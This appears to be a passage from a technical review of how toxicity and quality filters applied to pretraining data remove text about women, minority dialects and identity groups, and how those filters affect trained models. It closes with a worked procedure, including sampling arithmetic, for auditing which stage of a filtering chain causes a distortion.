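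The bound needs a limit on unfairness at each stage, and such limits are hard to set when a later decision depends on what else is left. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that in that case two stages are enough to produce any degree of unfairness, and that simple audits can miss it. Apertus's rule of removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language is such a decision. If an earlier filter had removed the worst pages in one language, the same quota would remove milder pages there than in other languages, even though the classifier's scores had not changed.

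## What the filters remove and what the model then learns

An error in a chain affects the model only if the filter removes enough text of some kind to change what the model learns. Several teams have measured what automated filters remove from web corpora, and a few have trained models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared the results.

### Whose names disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They matched names in the samples to Wikidata entries and grouped the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample contained 128,000 mentions of people, nearly four-fifths of them men. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each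 filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, 0.8 or more | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's fastText hate classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, 0.8 or more | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
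| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

C4 is an English corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, and profanity-check is an open classifier. The last two rows list quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source.

Women generally lost more mentions than men under the five harm filters. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate of Western men. The gap was negligible for Perspective, at 0.13% against 0.11%, or about four mentions per sample.

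The harm filters hardly change the overall gender balance either. The C4 word list, the strictest of them, lowers women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%, so nearly all of the imbalance was already in the web text. The OpenWebText quality filter raises women's share to about 25%.

A developer would presumably want some of these removals, because the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor. Others look like mistakes, since "married to" and "of white" were among the five Hatebase entries that matched most often. The study has no human labels for the removed sentences, so it does not show how many removals were of each kind.

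Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers dropped every page that contained a listed word, which removes far more text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of word list to whole documents and removed 21% of their version of C4.

### Classifiers that pick different text

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155 and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and Dolma's classifier flagged 77% of them. The two larger sets overlapped much less, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

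Dolma's classifier, a shared-ancestry filter, flagged about 350 sentences that Perspective also flagged and another 2,300 that Perspective passed. Much of this difference probably comes from Perspective's high threshold of 0.8. Still, a developer who replaced Perspective with Dolma's classifier at these settings would remove nearly six times as many sentences.

Quality filters could not replace harm filters. The quality filter based on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that a harm filter had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text.

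### Dialect and identity in text corpora

In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined what the C4 word list had removed. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), they found that the list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned marginalised identities, especially those with words such as "gay" or "lesbian". *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African-American English in pretraining corpora, reports that the list also removed text in that dialect disproportionately.

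*Data Caricatures* tested whether newer filters do better. It ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web documents in African-American English and in White-aligned English. Thirteen, including toxicity filters, gave the documents in African-American English lower average scores, which makes those documents more likely to be removed.

The comparison uses average scores, so it does not give the share of documents that would fall below a developer's threshold. The African-American documents were also about a third shorter on average, and a classifier built for tweets had identified the dialect. Either factor could have affected the size of the gap.

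The African-American English that remains in C4 is also unrepresentative. Annotators found features of the dialect in some C4 texts and judged that 51% of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the C4 documents that an automated search picked out as African-American English overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics.

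A more lenient filter would not fix this, because most of the 16 filters favored transcripts of real conversations over lyrics and tweets, and such transcripts are rare online. *Data Caricatures* suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

Few developers test for this before they filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and singled out Dolma, whose team checked its toxicity classifier on several English dialects. They also found that recent reports tend to disclose less about filtering than reports from a few years ago.

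### Who passes an image quality filter

DataComp's image corpus went through a safety filter and then, in the best-performing version, a quality filter. The quality filter uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches its picture and keeps the top 30% of pairs. It doesn't measure harm, but when Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs, captions with LGBTQ+ terms still passed less often than captions with other identity terms.

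Hong and colleagues then ran Amazon's face-analysis service on a sample and kept about 11,000 pictures with exactly one face. The service labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before the CLIP filter, and 63.9% more afterwards. The pass rates for male and female faces differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but so few pictures passed that this was enough to shift the balance. They call this exclusion amplification, because the smaller group shrinks further.

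Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, while older women passed less often than older men. When the team grouped faces by CLIP's associations with race, those in the Black group passed most often and the Asian group least often.

Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and 48% of them passed, so they would make up roughly 57% of the filtered corpus. This is to be expected from a model trained on English captions, but a developer who treats the score as a measure of quality will discard captions in other languages for a reason unrelated to their quality.

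Hong and colleagues found some of what the earlier safety filter had missed, but did not measure whom it had removed. About 1% of roughly 400,000 pairs came from websites that an online service classed as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable, and 211 had sexually explicit English captions. At that rate, the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs would contain around 7 million explicit captions. DataComp's image filter had flagged several times as many images as SafeSearch, so the corpus had probably lost many harmless pictures while still containing a good deal of explicit text.

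### Models trained on what Perspective passed

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports the most detailed test of how filtering affects a model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues scored C4 directly with Perspective, created three filtered versions by removing documents that scored above different thresholds, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each.

The toxicity measure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scores above 0.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text, so lower is better. The last two columns give the loss on C4 documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and on those it scored at 0.5 or above.

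| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, other prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering made the models less toxic, and human raters broadly agreed. But the mildest filter alone caused more than half of the rise in loss on toxic text, while barely affecting loss on other text. With the strictest filter, the model gave each correct token about 59% less probability than the unfiltered model did in text with high toxicity scores, and about 16% less in text with low scores. Overall, it predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

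Some of this loss must come from training on less text, since the filtering removed 78% of the documents. Comparing the results with those of a model trained on a random 22% of C4 would show how much.

Filtering also did more damage for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, but filtering increased the loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group tested. Tweets in African-American English were already harder for the model to predict, and filtering widened the gap.

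A filter can be seriously biased and barely change the loss, as Welbl and colleagues show for a related method that rejects a model's outputs after training. If such a filter accepts at least a share ε of outputs, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. With ε at 0.25 and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014. A filter that accepted a quarter of outputs would stay within this limit even if it rejected every text about a woman. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap does little to rule it out.

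The errors described earlier for identity terms also appeared in the filtered models' scores. Perspective scored some of the most heavily filtered model's texts above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". People usually disagreed with Perspective when it scored texts from strongly detoxified models above 0.75, so the toxicity it still measured was largely false alarms.

Perspective also rated the models' replies to African-American tweets as more toxic than their replies to White-aligned tweets, both before and after filtering. Human raters found no clear difference between the two sets of replies.

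Welbl and colleagues reduced toxicity, as measured by Perspective, more by selecting among the model's outputs than by deleting training data. They drew up to four continuations from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus and used a separate classifier to choose one. Toxicity fell to 31% on toxic prompts and 5% on other prompts, lower than with the strictest data filter.

Xu and colleagues' 2021 study found that detoxifying already-trained models, including by filtering their output, hurt African-American English more than White-aligned English. The study is often cited alongside this work as evidence that filtering harms minority dialects, but it did not test pretraining filters. Its finding therefore agrees with Welbl and colleagues' result but does not independently confirm it for training data.

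### Recognising toxicity and producing it

A model trained on little abuse may write less of it but also be worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues tested for both effects in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They also scored documents directly with Perspective. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive language, so any remaining weakness had to come from pretraining.

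The results for C4 are below. The last three columns give the percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Filter | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Generating toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Remove scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
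| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Remove scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |

Removing everything scoring above 0.5 cut toxic generation by about a third but reduced recognition by less than 2%. Recognition fell substantially only at a threshold of 0.3, where the score on the hardest test dropped from 84.2 to 75.6.

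The smaller changes in recognition may be noise. The paper reports two sets of results for the unfiltered C4 model, and scores on individual recognition tests differ by as much as 1.9 points between the two sets.

Removing the *least* toxic text improved recognition of toxicity and question answering, even though the model trained on less data. Losing text therefore does not by itself explain why ordinary filtering hurt question answering. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores were two and a half times as long as average in C4 and scored higher on the study's quality measure. In the Pile, books were the most toxic source and one of the best written. A toxicity filter may therefore remove novels as well as abuse.

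The two teams' thresholds are not directly comparable, partly because Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list. They removed 14% of it at a threshold of 0.7, while Welbl and colleagues removed 15% of C4 at 0.2.

The word list cannot be the whole explanation. Even if all the text it would have removed scored above 0.3, about 23% of the rest would still have scored above 0.3, compared with Welbl and colleagues' 15% above 0.2. The teams may have handled long documents differently or measured the corpus in different units. Drift in Perspective's scores does not explain much, because they mostly fell over time.

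### Removing knowledge

The case for deletion is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts. In Anthropic's weapons study, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering cut accuracy above chance by a third.

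The team trained both models in each pair on the same number of examples, replacing deleted documents with others from a larger pool. Neither Welbl and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues describe such a replacement. Accuracy on ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not drop significantly, and neither did scores on the team's measures of general knowledge, prose and code. Results for mathematics were noisier.

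The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would remove a third of a much more capable model's knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering text related to biological threats produced models that resisted later attempts to train the knowledge back in. They hypothesize that filtering works better here than for toxicity because precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of a model's opportunities to learn them. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests, on this hypothesis, are general habits that a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

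### Keeping some of the harmful text

Maini and colleagues provide the clearest case of a team using a large language model's labels to train a filter and then measuring the effect on a trained model. They trained models on only the safest documents, those with a score of 0, which excludes even mild swearing. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken such refusals.

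The model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on raw web text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it.

Their other additions to the training data worked better:

- Adding the mildly unsafe pages, rewritten in an educational style, lowered the rate to 33.6%.
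- Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request lowered it to 25.1%.
- Adding texts that explain why certain behaviour is harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

Deleting every page that scores above 0 is an extreme policy, so the result does not show that removing only the worst pages would backfire. The filter's false alarms may also have contributed to the result. If it discarded pages like the clinic's, the model lost examples of how to discuss a sensitive subject responsibly.

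Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and kept the amount of C4 constant. They expected the extra exposure to make toxicity easier to control afterwards.

Li and colleagues reason that each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, and that a model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. This ranges from 0, when the concept is fully separate, to 1, when its direction lies along the same line as another's. In a tiny model, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones and became less so as the team added examples. If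 toxicity is rare in training, pushing a model away from it may therefore damage unrelated abilities.

The team tested this by steering the models, shifting their activations away from the toxic direction as they generate text. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text and treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
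|---|---|---|---|
| C4, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, training on 4chan data made the model more toxic. With steering, the model trained on 4chan did better, but how much better depends on the comparison. At a loss of about 2.85, it scored less than half as high as the C4 model on ToxiGen but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts.

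Later training that rewards preferred answers, another common method, gave clearer support. It lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0 for the model trained with 4chan text, compared with 29.7 for the C4 model. The 4chan text did little to improve the results of ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations.

Beyond 10%, more 4chan text made the steered models worse again. Li and colleagues treat 10% as specific to their small models and advise developers to find their own figure. The study added one concentrated source of abuse to a fairly clean corpus. It did not test the effect of removing pages with a filter that raises many false alarms.

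### The cost of deletion and the cost of wrong labels

None of these experiments compares a model trained on data filtered with proxy labels to one trained on data from the same pool filtered with human labels. Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues used Perspective directly, so their results include its errors but not those of a second filter. Maini and colleagues used a chain, but they compared its filtered text with raw text, not with human-selected text. Anthropic has not made public the source of its filter's training labels.

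It is therefore hard to say how much of the measured harm comes from wrong labels and how much from deletion itself. Even a perfect filter would presumably weaken a model's ability to recognise abuse, because it would remove the examples. Worse prediction of Wikipedia sentences about actresses is more likely to reflect labelling errors, since those sentences are seldom toxic, but correctly removing pornography could also contribute by reducing the amount of text about women.

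The size of the models adds to the uncertainty. The models in the studies by Welbl, Longpre, Maini, Li and their colleagues had between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. A larger model might learn more from the few toxic examples that survive a filter, or be less affected by the removal of the rest.

### Deletion or tagging

A developer can also keep a flagged document and mark it, as Google did by adding control tokens to part of PaLM 2's training data. A model trained this way learns to associate each marker with a kind of text, and the developer can later supply a low-toxicity marker to steer its output.

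Li and colleagues tested two such methods, which Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. One adds Perspective's numerical score to each text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. On ToxiGen prompts, the models scored 22.0 and 19.0, about half the C4 model's 41.4. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 28.3 and 30.1, slightly below the C4 model's 31.2. Both methods also raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 0.1.

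Maini and colleagues had more success with a marker for unsafe content, which they inserted at random points in flagged documents. During generation, their method checks how likely the marker is to follow each candidate continuation and drops the half with the highest probabilities. Tagging, combined with their rewritten pages and refusals, reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when they introduced the marker only during later fine-tuning.

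The main objection to tagging harmful content is that the model still learns it. Chen and colleagues point out that a user might recover it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. That is a good reason to delete instructions for making a weapon rather than tag them. It is a weaker reason to delete insults and slurs, which most readers already know and which a model used for moderation has to understand.

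Tagging reduces the harm from a false alarm but does not eliminate it. If the first labeller wrongly flags the clinic's page and the page is deleted, the model never trains on it. If the page is tagged instead, the model can learn the facts about chlamydia and condoms, but it also learns to associate plain sexual-health advice with the marker for harm. When the developer steers the model away from that marker, its answers about sexual health may become evasive.

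Maini and colleagues found that their safety training did not increase refusals overall on 300 harmless requests that sounded risky, although their introduction mentions a modest increase. Neither they nor Li and colleagues report whether tagged models avoid subjects or dialects that the labeller had wrongly flagged.

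## How an auditor can trace a distortion to its stage

If a finished model gives evasive answers about sexual health or handles one dialect badly, the cause could be the first labeller, the second filter, the choice of sources, or something the developer did after pretraining. The developer's own tests may not reveal it, because the system that made the mistake often also supplied the test answers.

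### Tests that repeat the first labeller's mistakes

The wrong flag on the clinic's page can pass three checks in a row. When the developer tests the second filter, B, against labels from the first labeller, A, the flag counts as correct. When the developer then scores the filtered corpus with A, the corpus looks cleaner without the page. If the developer also grades the finished model with A, a model that avoids mentioning condoms may score better than one that explains how to use them.

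In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers trained systems on Perspective's labels and then tested them against Perspective's scores, or against benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. They call this circular evaluation. A system scores higher on such a test if it copies Perspective's errors than if it corrects them.

A team can know about this problem and still not avoid it entirely. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective rather than a classifier of their own because Perspective best matched the score they would use to judge the models. For their other method, which rejects a model's outputs, they wanted to avoid using Perspective as both filter and judge, so they trained a separate BERT classifier on Civil Comments. It reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out comments. The separation is only partial because the comments and their labels came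 from Jigsaw, which also develops Perspective, making this a shared-ancestry filter.

The team therefore also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. Few continuations from detoxified models score high, so the team sampled high-scoring ones more often and weighted the ratings to compensate. The ratings revealed the false alarms, described earlier, among high-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models.

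Those false alarms can dominate even if Perspective has not got any worse. As a model writes less toxic text, harmless text makes up a larger share of the text that still scores high, because precision falls with the base rate. The automated score therefore becomes less informative as a filter appears to work better.

The human ratings were also linked to Perspective, because the raters followed a slightly adapted version of its instructions. An auditor can therefore use the ratings to find mistakes in applying Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but not to judge whether that definition suits the task.

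### A procedure in seven steps

To find where an error arose, an auditor needs labels that did not come from the chain, and has to compare every stage with them:

1. Reconstruct the chain: which system labelled which documents, when, at what threshold, and which filter made the final decision.
2. Draw a sample from the documents as they were before filtering, stratified by group, source and score.
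3. Have people label the sample without seeing any automated score.
4. Run the sample through every stage and record each score and decision.
5. Estimate each stage's error rates for each group.
6. Replace one stage, leave the others alone and run the chain again.
7. Train small models on the resulting corpora and compare them.

The first step can rule out some possible causes with little work. If B is a shared-ancestry filter, Perspective's own model cannot have caused the distortion. If the raw crawl already contained very little text in a dialect, no filter caused most of the shortage. Pipelines also contain language, quality and deduplication filters, and an auditor who leaves these out may attribute their removals to the toxicity filter.

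### Choosing and weighting the sample

A purely random sample contains too few harmful pages to measure recall. In the earlier example of a million pages, B flagged 80,025 pages, of which 7,260 were harmful, and kept 919,975, of which 2,740 were harmful. An auditor who labels 500 flagged and 500 kept pages would find about 45 harmful ones among the flagged pages and one or two among the kept pages.

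Each flagged page in this sample represents 160 pages, and each kept page represents 1,840. The estimated recall is therefore 100% if none of the sampled kept pages is harmful, 80% if one is, and 66% if two are. The true recall is 73%. The auditor can make the estimate less variable by sampling more heavily from pages that score just below the threshold, where harmful pages are probably more common, and giving each of those pages less weight.

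A stratified sample can badly mislead readers if its results aren't weighted to match the full dataset. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements on 500 Common Crawl sentences with those of four pretraining filters and three guardrails (classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs during use). The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that a filter flagged. But the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the figure does not estimate how often the filters are wrong on the web.

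The comparison of groups covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Within that set, the word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. These percentages are the word list's share of each group's flagged sentences. They don't show how often each group's mentions were flagged overall, and the group with the higher rate in this set could have the lower rate in the full sample.

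The human labels need as much care as the sample. Two linguistics students labelled the 500 sentences and agreed on 85% of them, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues asked whether to remove a sentence and what harm could follow from keeping or removing it, rather than whether it was toxic. Those questions fit a pretraining corpus better than Jigsaw's question about whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion. For text in a dialect, some raters should speak that dialect. Where raters disagree, the auditor can calculate the error rates under both readings and see whether the conclusion changes.

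### Splitting a gap between two stages

Suppose an auditor has 4,000 documents that people judged harmless, 2,000 in a dialect and 2,000 not. The counts below use the same rates as the earlier example in which B picks up a dialect cue.

| Harmless documents | A flags | of which B flags | A passes | of which B flags | B flags in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in dialect | 300 | 270 | 1,700 | 102 | 372 |
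| 2,000 others | 100 | 90 | 1,900 | 57 | 147 |

The final false positive rates are 0.186 and 0.0735. The gap is 0.1125, or 225 documents.

To find A's part, the auditor calculates how many dialect documents B would have flagged if it had treated them like the others. In the second row, B flags 90% of the documents that A flagged and 3% of those that A passed. At those rates, B would have flagged 300 × 0.90 + 1,700 × 0.03 = 321 dialect documents. That is 174 more than in the other group, so A contributes 0.087 to the gap. B contributes the other 0.0255, or 51 documents, because it flagged 6%, rather than 3%, of the dialect documents that A had passed.

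The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If the auditor starts by giving the dialect documents A's general false positive rate, B's part is 0.0285 and A's is 0.084. Each part differs between the two orders by 0.003, the product of the two biases (0.10 × 0.03). This difference hardly matters here, but it grows when both biases are large. The auditor should then report both versions.

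This arithmetic shows the stage where the extra flags appear, which may not be where they originated. If B learned its dialect cue from A's labels, the whole gap originated in those labels. To test this, the auditor can retrain B on the same documents with human labels. If B no longer treats the dialect differently, the cue came from A's labels. If it still does, the cause is more likely to be B's design, the text B was first trained on, or the choice of documents in the sample.

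### How many documents the split requires

The number of harmless documents needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

A margin of 0.03 on a rate near 0.16 requires 574 harmless documents per group. With that many, the gap of 0.1125 has a margin of about 0.038 either way, so the auditor can be confident that B treats the groups differently.

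A sample large enough to establish a disparity can still be too small to identify which stage caused it. With 574 documents per group, B's estimated share of the gap is 0.0255, with a margin of error of about 0.029, so the auditor could not rule out that B added nothing. Reducing the margin to half the estimate would take about 2,900 harmless documents per group. Documents from the same website tend to resemble each other, which raises the required number further.

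Testing many groups at several stages also produces false findings by chance. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests of whether a language model's labels disagreed more with some groups of people than with others. To account for the number of tests, it divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 21, and no difference met the stricter threshold. On one dataset, however, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black evaluators and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. A stricter threshold prevents false alarms, but it can also hide a real gap in a small group. An auditor can reduce that risk by choosing a few main comparisons in advance, because fewer tests require a less strict threshold.

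### Replacing one stage at a time

To test A's role, an auditor can have people or a different labeller relabel the same sample, then retrain B on the new labels in the same way. To test B's role, the auditor can train another kind of classifier on A's original labels. Each new filter should remove the same share of the corpus as the old one, because a stricter filter can look more biased just by removing more. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not match the shares, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the classifiers from those of their thresholds.

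Training a large model on every version of the corpus would cost too much. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes small proxy models as a standard tool for choosing training data, and reports that training data affects small and large models consistently. This supports testing on small models, but a small model may never learn rare facts that a large one would, so its performance may not drop when a filter removes them.

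The comparison also needs a corpus from which the same amount of text was removed arbitrarily. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing the toxic sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, made a small model considerably less biased and slightly worse at its tasks. Removing equally many non-toxic sentences caused the same loss of performance but a smaller drop in bias. The loss of performance therefore came from having less text, and the extra reduction in bias came from removing toxic sentences in particular.

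An auditor of a proxy-label chain could train small models on four corpora: the unfiltered text, the chain's output, the output of the same kind of filter trained on human labels, and a version of the text with random removals. If only the model trained on the chain's output does badly in a dialect, the proxy labels are the likely cause. If the model trained on human-filtered text does equally badly, deletion itself is the more likely cause. The experiments on filtered models described earlier lack this comparison. The auditor should train each model several times from different random starting points, because small models' results vary from run to run.

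### Pairs of texts

When human labels are scarce, an auditor can give a stage two texts that differ only in dialect or in an identity term. If both texts mean the same thing, they should get the same label. If the stage flags one and passes the other, one of the labels is wrong, and the auditor can tell this without knowing which.

Only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the gap. Suppose a filter flags just the dialect version in 120 of 1,000 pairs and just the standard version in 30. The gap is 9 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used in their dialect audit, compares these two counts:

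(120 − 30)² / (120 + 30) = 54

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When fewer than 25 pairs have different outcomes, Kim and colleagues calculate the exact probability instead.

The test depends on the two texts meaning the same thing. To check this, Kim and colleagues had a second language model translate every dialect prompt back into standard English and compared the results with the originals for toxicity and content. The differences were negligible, which is good evidence that the rewriting preserved the meaning, but it doesn't show that a native speaker of the dialect would write the prompts that way. One of their pairs describes a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. The open filter NSFW-T scored it 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African-American English.

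They also used the pairs to find the stage where the bias entered. They ran the pairs through text filters and through an image generator with and without safety measures, starting both images in a pair from the same random noise so that only the wording differed. The image generator alone treated the dialects much alike. The disparity came from the safety measures that process text.

In a chain of proxy labels, the auditor can send every pair to both A and B. If only B scores the two items in a pair differently, this suggests that B introduced the distortion. If only A does, this shows that B smoothed out A's error. If both do, this suggests that B inherited the error from A, though B may also have learned the same cue elsewhere.

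Paired texts show whether a filter reacts to dialect. To measure how much dialect text the corpus lost, the auditor also needs the labelled sample of real documents, because real dialect documents differ from other documents in topic, length and source. If many of them are song lyrics, for example, a filter might remove them for swearing and hardly react to the dialect itself.

### Control sets

An auditor can check whether a labeller changed during use by rescoring a fixed set of texts at intervals. If the scores change, Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to rescore all earlier models and mark or remove any results they cannot update. A developer collecting proxy labels can likewise relabel the earlier documents.

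The control set can be fairly small if it only has to reveal a broad update. If an update changes the labels of 5% of texts, a random set of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If it changes 1%, the set needs 299 texts for the same chance. But an update that affects only one dialect could go unnoticed in a set with few texts in that dialect, so the set should include enough texts from every group the audit covers. Texts that score near the threshold are especially useful, since a small change in score can change their label. If the control set has human labels, an auditor can also see whether an update corrected errors or introduced them.

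An auditor can also use control texts to confirm that they have the right second filter. If the developer logged B's decisions, the auditor can run the supplied copy on the same documents and compare the results. A mismatch suggests that the copy, the threshold or the text preparation differs from the developer's.

### Testing a service with few queries

A commercial first labeller may charge per request or limit the number of requests. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the most informative texts to send and estimates the difference in AUC between two groups. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

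The auditor first sends a small set of texts and fits two BERT models to the scores that come back. Both models must roughly reproduce every score received so far, but one is fitted to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between their two estimates. The auditor then sends the texts on which the models disagree most, fits them again, and repeats this until the range is narrow enough.

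In one test, the team built a hate-speech classifier with a known gap of about 0.14 by flipping training labels on comments about marginalised groups. The method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The method needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748, although random sampling was more accurate for roughly the first 100.

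The method reduces the number of queries but not the number of human labels, because it needs the true label and the group for every text it might send. The pools in both tests held around 50,000 texts. The method also takes a lot of computing because the auditor retrains the models in each round. When the small models differ a lot from the audited service, Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a working estimate that is not guaranteed to contain the true gap.

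AUC can also miss the error that matters for training-data filters. Suppose a service adds 0.2 to the score of every dialect document. The AUC within the dialect doesn't change, because the documents stay in the same order, but many more harmless documents cross the threshold. The German bias in Perspective may have been partly a shift like this. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that their approach could also cover gaps in false positive rates, but they did not test this.

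Several auditors can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a system in which each auditor sends its own queries to a language model and passes only summary statistics to the others. Together they get a larger and more varied sample than any could collect alone, without revealing their queries. That could help groups whose members do not want to share private messages in their dialect.

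### Getting more out of a few human labels

If an auditor has 500 human labels and uses a strong language model to label another 100,000 documents, counting all the labels alike can produce a wrong estimate. In each application tested in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals calculated this way missed the true value. The paper introduces a method that estimates the overall figure from the automated labels and corrects that estimate using the human labels.

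*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate in a general form:

estimate = λ × (average automated label on the documents without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × automated label) on the documents with both

The number λ sets how much weight the automated labels get. With λ at 0, the estimate is just the average human label.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the removed dialect documents were truly harmful. A language model labels 40% of 100,000 removed documents harmful. In another 500, chosen at random, the model labels 210 harmful and people label 150 harmful. These labels overlap on 140 documents, so the model raised 70 false alarms and missed 10 harmful documents.

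| Method | Estimated share harmful | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 30.0% | 4.0 points |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 28.0% | 3.4 points |
| Correction with λ = 0.63 | 28.7% | 2.9 points |

With λ at 1, the language model's 40% drops by 12 points, the amount by which the model's figure exceeded the human figure on the 500 documents. In this example, a λ of 0.63 gives the smallest margin. Reaching that margin without the model would take more than 900 human labels.

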